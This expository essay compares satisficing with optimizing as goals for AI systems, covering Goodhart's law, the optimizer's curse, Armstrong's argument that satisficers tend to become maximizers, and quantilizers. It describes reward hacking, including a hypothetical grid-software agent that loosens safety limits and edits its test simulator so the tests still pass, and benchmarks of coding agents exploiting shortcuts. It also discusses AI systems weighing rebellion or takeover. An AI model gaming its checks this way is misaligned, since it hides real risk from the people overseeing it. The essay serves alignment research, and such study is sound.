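# Satisficing and Optimizing as Design Choices for AI Goals and for Long-Term Strategy

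## What it means to satisfice and what it means to optimize

To optimize is to choose the best available option by some measure of value. To satisfice is to set a level that counts as good enough and accept an option that reaches it. Researchers in economics, psychology and management have studied both since the 1950s, as descriptions of how people decide and as advice on how they should. Designers of AI systems now face the same choice when they decide how hard a system should push toward the goal they give it. People who think about humanity's long-term future also face it, and they disagree over whether to secure an acceptable outcome or aim for the best one.

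### Expected utility

The standard theory of optimizing under uncertainty uses expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an action, an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

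Suppose a person selling a house has an offer of $16,000, and refusing it would lead, with equal probability, to a later sale at $25,000 or at $10,000. If the seller's utility is the number of dollars, waiting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 25,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 17,500, so a maximizer refuses the offer. But utility need not be proportional to money. A seller with an urgent debt might assign a utility of 0 to $10,000, 60 to $16,000 and 100 to $25,000. Waiting then has an expected utility of 50 and selling now has a utility of 60, so a maximizer with these values accepts the offer.

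### Simon's aspiration level

The house example comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), though the odds do not. Simon's seller considers $15,000 acceptable, takes the first offer of at least that much, and never works out the chances of a better one. Simon borrowed the term "aspiration level" from psychology for the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results; a plainer word is "threshold". Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"*, traces the idea to a book Simon published in 1947. The 1955 paper describes the model but does not use the word "satisfice". In a companion paper of 1956, Simon wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize", and asked how simple a method of choosing could be while still explaining their behavior.

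One objection to a rule that treats both $16,000 and $25,000 as "satisfactory" is that it ignores a rational seller's preference for the larger sum. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A simple threshold may also approximate the seller's real preferences well enough when extra money brings little extra utility. An appendix to the paper derives the best possible threshold for any given day, which is the price the seller can expect from holding out and choosing well afterwards. A seller can therefore optimize the threshold, but calculating it takes nearly complete knowledge of future offers. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in.

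In Simon's model, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. This rule is sensible for a person. But a very capable AI system would find most thresholds easy to meet, so the rule would drive its threshold up toward the maximum. A designer who wants the system to stop at "enough" therefore has to leave this rule out.

### Two reasons to settle for enough

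Simon proposed satisficing because finding the best option can take too much search. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal sequences. Looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move could cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews the research that followed and finds that satisficing can fall short of optimizing when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known and the calculation is feasible. Satisficing can beat more elaborate methods when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or when the calculation is too large for any machine.

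Another reason to satisfice is that the goal itself may be wrong. If the score leaves out something that matters, the highest-scoring option may be the worst one the agent could choose, even if finding it takes no effort. Faster computers make the difficulty of search a weaker reason to satisfice, but they make a faulty goal a stronger one, because a better searcher is better at finding options that score well but have little value. Most AI proposals for "good enough" goals are based on this second worry, even when they borrow Simon's vocabulary.

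### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is the measurable goal that designers give a system in place of what they want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its reward goes up, but so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout, which the proxy objective does not measure.

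The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small example in which a language model can give three answers to a prompt, and a scoring model rates them partly on real quality and partly on an irrelevant feature.

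| Answer | Probability before optimization | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality are positively correlated across the answers the model ordinarily gives, so anyone checking the scoring model on a sample would find it informative. Answers drawn at random have an average quality of 0.743, but a maximizer always picks C, which has a quality of 0.4.

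A satisficer could instead draw answers from the same distribution and stop at the first that scores 0.6 or more. It would reject B, end with A about 96% of the time, and get an average quality of 0.88, which is better than either random choice or maximizing. But that result depends on the threshold and the order of search. At a threshold of 0.63, only C would qualify. Even at 0.6, a satisficer that examined C first would accept it, but it usually finds A first because A is much more common. Simon remarked of chess that no theory predicts the order in which a player examines the alternatives.

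Goodhart's law describes a risk, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimized. The result depends largely on how often the proxy makes very large errors. A proxy score can be treated as the true value plus an error. If huge errors are rare compared with huge true values, a very high score mostly reflects a very good outcome. In the case that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) labels "no Goodhart", maximizing the proxy also maximizes the true goal. When huge errors are more common, the law can take either of two forms distinguished in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. In the weak form, further optimization becomes useless, and in the strong form, it makes the true outcome worse. A designer seldom knows beforehand which case applies, because ordinary outcomes include few extreme scores.

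Coding agents provide current evidence, because automated tests are often used as a proxy for working software. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checks their code against hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passes nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grows by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size. Some of that gap may reflect inability, since smaller models have larger gaps, but either way the visible score overstates how well the software works. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines how agents work through tasks and finds that on hard problems frontier models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

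Perhaps designers could simply repair the proxy, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers some support for this. Across 13 models, agents exploited shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%, and simple changes that closed loopholes cut exploitation by 87.7% without lowering task success. Yet models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited shortcuts more often on harder versions. Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can usually patch any failure they have identified, but object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

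They back the objection with a theorem that compares ignorance of the world with ignorance of what the designer wants. An agent that acts at random does little good and little harm. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and stays down. An agent that understands the world fully but maximizes an arbitrary goal is, they argue, far more dangerous. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below some safety level between those of the two agents. To keep a fully informed maximizer above that level, the proxy must carry at least (1/*p*) × *D* bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any one specific outcome, and *D* measures how far the safety level lies above what an arbitrary goal would deliver. When any specific outcome is very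 unlikely to be attainable, 1/*p* may be in the millions or billions.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which is hardly true of human preferences. A second version lets a system generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between them. Both versions describe a demanding case, and a reward model that generalizes well could need much less information. A companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However small the information budget, there is some proxy that a system can pursue with limited optimization pressure and do better than acting at random. This proves that a useful amount of optimization exists but doesn't show how to find it.

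### The optimizer's curse

Selecting the option that scores highest causes a milder problem even when the measure has no systematic error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose every option is worth 0 and each estimate is right on average, with a standard error of 1. The chosen option is then the one whose estimate has the most favorable error.

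| Number of options | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The figures for up to ten options are Smith and Winkler's, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). Those for more than ten options come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which approximates the average maximum of *n* such estimates as (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)^4.

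On average, the estimate for the chosen option is never too low. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the overestimate for the truly best option, which averages zero.

Equal options are the worst case. With three options worth −1, 0 and +1, the winner looks only 0.54 too good, and the decision maker picks the right one 73% of the time. (The original paper printed 0.22; Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the error right, and the corrected bias fades more slowly than they had first thought.)

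The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a decision can still be good when the estimate behind it is too optimistic, so the curse alone isn't an argument against optimizing. If every option is worth 0, for example, choosing the one with the luckiest estimate does no harm. The choice suffers when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a spread of 100 lives. Half had estimates with errors of about 50 lives, and the other half had errors of about 200. The charity with the highest estimate came from the noisier half 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring that half saved nearly twice as many lives.

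Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by shrinking it toward a prior guess. The weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true values. In titotal's simulation, the weight is 0.8 for the well-measured charities and 0.2 for the noisy ones, and choosing the charity with the highest corrected estimate beats every other strategy tried. Random error is therefore a reason to correct the estimates and then maximize. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and a designer who has overlooked a drawback does not know that.

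A threshold doesn't remove the bias either. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that accepting an option because its estimate passes a positive threshold also overvalues it. In the example where everything is worth 0, a satisficer that accepts the first estimate above 1 overvalues its choice by about 1.5, roughly the same error as a maximizer choosing the best of ten. But the satisficer's error depends only on the threshold, so it stays at about 1.5 whether there are ten options or a million, while the maximizer's error keeps growing.

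### Painting one car pink

AI researchers use "mild optimization" to mean any design that pursues a goal without searching for extreme ways to score higher on it. Their usual example is a request to paint one car pink, made by someone who wants the system to paint the car and then stop.

It is surprisingly hard to write down a goal that an AI will stop pursuing once it has done enough. A maximizer whose utility is the number of pink cars will paint every car within reach and then build more. Capping the utility, at 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, may not prevent this kind of excess, because the system can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and a 0.9999 chance of a pink car has a higher expected utility than a 0.999 chance. It may go on checking, guarding and painting spares for as long as that adds anything to the probability. If the system may instead accept any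 plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can paint one car and stop, but it can also choose the plan with all the checking, guarding and spares, since that plan meets the threshold too.

Telling a system to keep its side effects small is not enough to make it mild. A system that minimizes its impact as hard as it can is still an optimizer, and it will exploit any flaw in the measure of impact as hard as it would have pursued its original task. A mild system limits how hard it searches, whatever its goal. Later proposals try to build in this limit directly. One is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring part of a range of ordinary actions.

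For AI, the question is whether designers can specify a goal or a way of choosing that leads a system to do useful work, stop when the result is good enough, and still stop there as it becomes more capable. People trying to improve humanity's long-term prospects can put avoiding disaster first, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule advises, or aim for a future close to the best possible. Their search also takes time and effort, and their goal may also be mistaken, but they can debate and revise it as they go, which a system with a fixed proxy cannot do.

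## Agents that stop at a threshold, and whether they stay that way

Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make nine paperclips and then stop. Paperclips are the standard example in this literature because nobody would want a world full of them. U is the number of paperclips, which serves as the utility, and E[U] is its expected value. "Nine is enough" can mean several different things, and much of the disagreement about satisficing agents comes from people using one word for all of them.

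The designer can cap the utility function at 9, so that the system is still a maximizer but maximizes E[min(U, 9)]. Or the designer can leave the utility function alone and have the system accept any action for which E[U] is at least 9. This second system is a satisficer in the strict sense, and "satisficer" has that meaning from here on. A target band adds a ceiling, so the system accepts only actions for which E[U] lies between, say, 8.5 and 9.5.

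| Option | E[U] | Satisficer with threshold 9 | Value under a cap, E[min(U, 9)] | Target band, 8.5 to 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | accepts | 9 | accepts |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | accepts | 8.1 | accepts |
| 20 for certain | 20 | accepts | 9 | rejects |
| 10^-100 chance of 10^101, otherwise none | 10 | accepts | 9 × 10^-100 | rejects |

The gamble in the last row comes from a reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short LessWrong post that set off much of this debate. The gamble will almost certainly produce nothing, but a satisficer accepts it because its expected utility is 10^-100 × 10^101 = 10. A system with capped utility takes the nine certain paperclips instead. The target band excludes the gamble only because 10 is above its ceiling. If the chance were 0.9 × 10^-100, E[U] would be 9 and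 the gamble would fall within the band. Both the satisficer's choice and the target band depend only on expected utility, which a minute chance of an enormous number can bring to the required level.

### Why a cap does not limit effort

A cap handles that gamble well, but it doesn't solve the pink-car problem of endless checking and guarding. If a plan yields nine paperclips with probability *p* and none otherwise, its expected utility under the cap is 9*p*, which keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. For the car, raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 to expected utility.

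That gain is tiny, but a maximizer compares it only with what other actions offer, and once it has painted the car, no other action offers any gain. An uncapped maximizer could go on to paint more cars, but the capped one can only raise the probability that its one car is painted. It will put every resource it can reach into doing so unless its utility function gives it a reason not to.

One repair is to penalize effort. If each extra check subtracts 0.001 from utility, a check that gains 0.0009 isn't worth making, and the system stops. This works as long as the penalty covers everything that matters. A system penalized for using electricity but not for blocking the street will block the street for as long as that helps. An incomplete penalty therefore brings back the problem that made the proxy objective dangerous, which is that it leaves out some harms.

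Another commenter on Armstrong's post proposed penalizing any excess, so that the system's goal is exactly nine paperclips. Armstrong replied that this is still a maximizer. It could take over the universe to build ever better ways to check that there are exactly nine and to prevent itself from making a tenth by accident.

### Armstrong's argument

A satisficer avoids this trap. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is nine and it has no reason to count them again. Armstrong acknowledges this advantage but argues that it doesn't last in an agent that can rewrite its own code.

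The argument starts from a comparison between two agents with the same knowledge and the same abilities:

E[U, if a maximizer of U makes the decisions] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer makes the decisions]

A satisficer sometimes passes over the decision with the highest expected utility, so it can at best match a maximizer. If it has a strategy that is good enough, handing that strategy to a maximizer is therefore good enough too. Turning itself into a maximizer may also be easier, because the rewrite is short and the strategy may be long and complicated. Armstrong writes that unless the designers have programmed very good criteria against this, "we should assume satisficers are as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers."

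Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer, such as when a company has a policy of shutting down any system it finds to be one. A commenter raised a different case, suggesting that a satisficer would make modest demands because an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition. The exception does not cover this case, because a maximizer can also make modest demands when those have the best prospects.

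The step about ease is weaker. The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer whenever its present strategy is, but it does not show which of the two plans the satisficer would pick. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on the order in which it searches.

### Sally on the game show

The commenter BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

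Sally works out her prospects before the toss. If she wins, she will face an offer of 9, which meets her threshold, so she will take it. As a satisficer she can therefore expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which isn't enough. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, and could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Turning herself into a maximizer before the show meets her threshold and staying as she is does not, so she rewrites herself.

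Sally has a reason to change under any tie-breaking rule except always choosing the larger prize, not just under her habit of taking the first acceptable offer. After she wins the toss, 9 and 10 both meet her threshold, so she could pick either. If she refuses the 9 with probability *r*, her expected total is 8.5 + *r*/2, which reaches 9 only if *r* is 1.

The example depends on where the threshold lies. Nine is the most any agent could expect from this game, so only an optimal strategy meets a threshold of nine. With a threshold of 8.75, Sally would only need to become an agent that refuses the first offer half the time. With a threshold of 8.5, she has no reason to change. Even at nine, she needn't become a maximizer in general, because a binding resolution to refuse the first prize on this show would be enough.

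Commenters soon noticed that an agent which chooses a whole strategy in advance, and then keeps to it, does not need to rewrite itself. Sally's problem arises because she applies the threshold again at each step. An agent that applies it once, to the complete plan for the evening, adopts the plan "refuse the 9". Armstrong took this as further support, because such a satisficer "would behave as a maximiser already". That is true in Sally's game, but where several strategies clear the threshold, as one commenter replied, the agent can still choose among them by whatever rule it used before, so it remains closer to a satisficer than to a maximizer. Armstrong fell back on the argument that an agent with limited foresight, unsure whether it could work out every strategy beforehand, might become a maximizer as a precaution.

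A threshold above anything attainable is worse than a tight one, because the agent never stops searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies this in a standard learning problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and tries to find one that exceeds a set level. The agent scores each action by multiplying the action's share of past trials by the difference between its reward and the threshold, which is negative if the reward falls short. When an action beats the threshold, trying it more often raises its score, and the agent settles on it. When every action falls short, trying one more often lowers its score, so the agent keeps switching between actions.

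### Indifference

Most satisficers are not in Sally's position, and a commenter asked Armstrong why an agent whose expected utility as a satisficer is already high enough wouldn't be content to stay one. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would in itself meet the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not. The second half of that answer is doubtful, because an agent with an ordinary plan for making nine paperclips meets the requirement by carrying out the plan. The agent is then indifferent between the ordinary plan and rewriting itself as a maximizer, since both meet the threshold.

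This conclusion is weaker than the claim in the title of Armstrong's post, that satisficers *want* to become maximizers, but it should not reassure a designer much. A satisficer with an easy goal has a vast number of acceptable plans, so its tie-breaking rule determines nearly everything it does, whereas the rule matters little for a maximizer because exact ties are rare.

By 2015 Armstrong had come to think that the real problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined. Suppose an agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5, and it can press a button one minute from now that makes a paperclip. Pressing the button is enough, but the agent could also spend the minute turning itself into a paperclip maximizer, which would press the button too. It could turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything else, since for any goal, an agent that pursues either that goal or its opposite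 will generally be willing to press the button. It could also release another agent to remake the universe and then press the button. The definition of a satisficer doesn't include the minimal behavior people imagine, so the designer has to specify it.

An agent that stops at a threshold is hard to specify. If it breaks ties by speed, it maximizes speed. If it breaks ties by least effort, the measure of effort becomes a new proxy objective. In the 2011 discussion, Armstrong described an attempt to keep an agent satisficing by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the threshold. Such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expected utility would not fall if no new information arrived.

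Several commenters thought Armstrong had created the problem by leaving satisfaction out of the utility function. One argued that a satisficer with the limit built into its utility function would have no incentive to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent would already be a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, whereas the other kind of satisficer tends to become one, so the remaining dispute was only about words.

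The two kinds of agent behave differently. An agent with utility capped at nine has a reason to refuse an uncapped successor, because the successor would trade nine certain paperclips for the 10^-100 gamble. On Sally's show it would gain nothing from a rewrite, because a prize of 10 counts as 9 and the capped expectation is 8.5 either way. Capping the utility function removes the objection that the agent would turn into something worse, but the capped agent still pursues certainty endlessly.

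### Consistent but not stable

*Reflective stability*, a LessWrong reference page, uses satisficers to distinguish reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of a successor that decides in the same way, and reflectively stable if it would approve *only* of such successors. A paperclip maximizer is stable in its goal because a successor that cared about staples would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer is consistent because another satisficer would do well enough, but it isn't stable because a maximizer would also do well enough.

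Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) goes further and argues that satisficers are not consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximizers. The two descriptions are compatible if consistency depends on the situation. A satisficer approves of an ordinary satisficing successor when that successor would reach the threshold. On the game show, a successor that decides as Sally does can expect only 8.5, so she has to reject it.

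Sally's predicament has a well-known parallel in causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that causes the best results. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an agent that will soon face an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Before it is copied, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate, which will cause both copies to cooperate. Causal decision theory therefore recommends that the agent stop using it. An ordinary satisficer's rule, by contrast, permits it to stop satisficing but also permits it to continue.

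Maximizers have a stronger guarantee than satisficers. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent that starts with an optimal policy will keep acting optimally under any policy it later adopts by rewriting itself. The theorem assumes the agent foresees how a rewrite will change its later actions and judges the results by its present goals. Without that foresight, the agent is "simply indifferent" to self-modification and may damage itself as a result. A satisficer is also indifferent, even with perfect foresight. The theorem also requires perfect rationality, and an agent that makes mistakes can rewrite itself for the worse.

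Locking the satisficer's code would stop it from rewriting itself, but not from building a helper. A commenter on the 2011 post thought this was the more realistic danger: an easy and effective way to reach many thresholds is to build a maximizing machine that gathers resources, and that machine may carry on after its maker is satisfied. *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point, stating it more technically as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." Its example is a very lazy person who seems safe to be around until they find an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hand over all the work.

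It is hard for a designer to define which helpers an agent should be forbidden to build because they optimize. Even a thermostat pushes a room toward one temperature, and an agent that isn't allowed to build anything like a thermostat can't do much useful work. A workable rule would have to limit the total optimization done by the agent and its helpers, so the designer would need a way to measure optimization.

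### A ceiling on expected utility

The satisficer accepts a maximizer because its rule sets no upper limit on expected utility. If a plan is acceptable, so is any plan with higher expected utility. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) identifies this as the source of the problem and considers a target band as a remedy. An agent that must keep E[U] between two bounds can't simply turn itself into a maximizer of U, because the maximizer would usually overshoot the upper bound.

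In the companion post, where he denies that satisficers are consistent, Armstrong gives the example of an agent that will see two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and then choose one as its utility. Always choosing the larger gives an expected utility of 2/3, and choosing blindly gives 1/2. If the agent accepts only expected utilities in a narrow band around 1/2, choosing blindly is acceptable and maximizing isn't.

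For a slightly higher band, Armstrong proposes an odd policy of taking the larger number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise choosing blindly. (The post gives this policy an expected utility of 19/48, which can't be right, because blind choice does better. It uses 1/3 as the average of the larger of two numbers drawn between 1/2 and 1. The correct average is 5/6, which makes the total 25/48.) The example is meant to show that no natural utility function would lead a maximizer to behave this way, so some agents don't maximize U and have no general reason to start.

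But another policy has exactly the same expected utility. Choose blindly seven times out of eight, and one time in eight be a maximizer:

7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 2/3 = 25/48.

The band doesn't distinguish between these two policies. Armstrong acknowledges in general terms that the design doesn't exclude a random mixture of an extreme, highly optimized policy and a useless one. In reply to a commenter's challenge, Armstrong conceded that an agent which maximizes and then adds deliberate inefficiency "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. If the designer fears the outcome a maximizer would bring about, a design that allows a one-in-eight chance of it is hardly safe.

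The band doesn't make the agent stable either. If the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, it can turn itself into a maximizer of a new utility function, worth 1 when U falls inside the band and 0 otherwise. Under any uncertainty, that maximizer has the same problem as the capped system. An agent with a band may also have reason to avoid learning, because new evidence can move its expected utility out of range. Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected it to usually change into something else very fast, though not into a maximizer of U. Researchers have since done more work on agents with target ranges, which a later section covers.

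### Whether current models stop at enough

Jemal Young (2026), in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, objects that all of this concerns idealized agents and doesn't describe the systems people have built. Young argues that current models are satisficers. They finish a task and stop, and they don't seem to reason about removing the last bit of uncertainty from the result. Young expects open-ended goals to come from training on open-ended tasks, if they come at all, and thinks a model trained on limited tasks is very unlikely to develop such goals internally.

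People who replied gave different reasons for doubt. One argued that models stop mainly because they lose track of long tasks, so the same values with better abilities would produce maximizing behavior. Another argued that people will ask for open-ended work, such as making the world much better, and that a system able to do it must be guided by something open-ended. The same commenter doubted that minds are often indifferent. A mind choosing between two options usually has some reason to favor one, and it would be even stranger for it to find no change that it prefers to leaving things as they are. If that is right, a real system would seldom be a pure satisficer, and its behavior above the threshold would depend on whatever minor preferences it acquired in training.

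Some evidence suggests that language models do not reliably stop at an adequate result. *SimulCost* (2026) has them tune physics simulations in which every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model had an adequate result early on but kept looking for the "optimal solution", despite being told explicitly that every attempt added to the cost. They also found the opposite mistake, where a model accepted the first result that converged and ignored signs that something was wrong with it.

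Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) report more dramatic failures in *BioBlue*. They asked two models to keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models largely succeeded with a single quantity, but with two independent quantities they often did well for a while and then drove one far past its target. In one run of GPT-4o mini, the second quantity was 5 units too high at step 8 and 10,978 too high at step 100. The model received a growing penalty at each step, so it was failing by the measure it had been given rather than exploiting a flaw in it.

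These runs don't confirm Armstrong's mechanism, since no model rewrote itself or considered a successor. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions, or defaulting to maximization when unsure. The two models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also far weaker than the models of late 2026. But the runs are evidence against assuming that a language model will respect a limit because it has understood the instruction. They are also stronger evidence against Young's view that current models are natural satisficers than the ordinary experience of seeing a chatbot finish its answer is for it.

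*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that developers could train a model to talk and act like an easily satisfied person, and even to decline some invitations to build harder-working servants. But it predicts that this behavior would be superficial and would wear off in a system able to cure cancer. It argues that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little, not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. This judgment rests on the record of theoretical attempts like those described here, and no experiment has yet tested it on a system that can redesign itself.

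### Putting a capped agent's preferences to use

Some researchers have stopped trying to build agents that don't maximize and instead study how a maximizer with bounded utility would behave. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to have a utility of about 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars. This function keeps rising with wealth but flattens out quickly. A wealth of $394 gives a utility of 0.98, and owning the universe gives at most 1.

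Suppose such a system has goals its developers never intended and estimates a 50% chance of seizing control of everything if it rebels. If it cooperates, it estimates a 51% chance that people will honor a promise to pay it $394. Rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5 and cooperation slightly more, so it cooperates. A capped system goes on guarding a pink car for the same reason, because it prefers a small improvement in the odds to any increase in the prize. Here the developers arrange for cooperation to offer the better odds.

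Forethought also argues that these preferences are reflectively stable. The agent is an expected utility maximizer, so it has no inconsistency to repair, and nobody can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. It has no reason to change just because a person would find it foolish to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe.

The weak point is the comparison of odds. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) makes a related proposal, to give AI systems whatever cheap things they turn out to want as long as they aren't caught undermining human control. It calculates that if a system has only such wants, and cooperation gives it 99% of the most it could cheaply get, it has no reason to rebel until its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their word.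 At 90% confidence, that limit is about 89%. Both proposals accept that a sufficiently powerful system would pass the limit, and both fail if the system also has an ambitious want that can't be satisfied cheaply. Forethought reports that risk aversion trained on small gambles carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones.

### Which versions the charge defeats

A threshold doesn't guarantee that a satisficer able to rewrite itself or build other agents will stay a satisficer, because it doesn't exclude a maximizing successor. A designer who relies on the threshold alone therefore has no protection against one. The case for predicting that a satisficer will become a maximizer is much weaker, because it has a positive reason to change only when its present way of deciding would miss the threshold, as Sally's would. Having it judge whole strategies removes that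 reason but leaves it indifferent to whether it changes. A generous threshold makes a change less necessary, but it also makes more plans acceptable.

Armstrong's argument that satisficers tend to become maximizers does not apply to an agent with capped utility, which maximizes from the start and would resist losing its cap. Such an agent will keep working to become more certain of reaching the cap, however, and may build a tireless helper to do so. The argument as Armstrong first stated it also fails for an agent that aims for a target band, because a full maximizer would overshoot the band. But that agent could still choose a mixture of strategies that includes full maximizing.

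Simon's house seller does not face these problems, and neither does any program that compares a fixed list of options by a fixed method, because becoming a maximizer is not on the list. The problems arise when a system can search over plans that include new programs and new agents. Besides a threshold on expected utility, such a system needs a rule that makes drastic plans less likely than ordinary ones. The quantilizer's random choice among ordinary actions is one such rule, though whether a quantilizer would keep to it is a separate question.

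## How quantilizers work and what they guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer chooses at random among ordinary actions, so it is fairly unlikely to choose a plan that people would hardly ever carry out, even if the plan scores very well. Taylor proved an upper limit on that probability in only a few lines.

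### The procedure

A quantilizer reaches a decision in four steps.

1. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability. This might be the probability that a person in the same position would take the action.
2. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, using its proxy objective as the utility function.
3. It works down from the top of the ranking and keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to a set fraction, *q*.
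4. It draws one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer draws from the top 1% of ordinary behavior, measured by probability rather than by number of actions. A thousand bizarre plans that people almost never carry out may together make up only a small part of that 1%.

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Then *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q* for the actions it keeps and 0 for the rest. If adding an action would push the kept actions' total probability under *D* past *q*, the quantilizer keeps just enough of that action's probability to reach *q*.

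The three answers from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that illustrated Goodhart's law earlier also show how this works. Answer C makes up only 2% of the language model's ordinary answers, but it has the highest proxy score and the lowest true quality. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps all of C's 2% and fills the remaining 8% of its top 10% with A. It then gives C with probability 0.02/0.1 = 20% and A with probability 80%.

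| *q* | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 96% | 0 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. At *q* = 0.02 it always picks C, as a maximizer would. Each reduction of *q* in the table raises the proxy score, but true quality peaks at *q* = 0.51, and below about 0.064 the quantilizer does worse than imitation.

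As *q* approaches 0, a quantilizer becomes a maximizer within the base distribution. It still never takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, however well that action would score.

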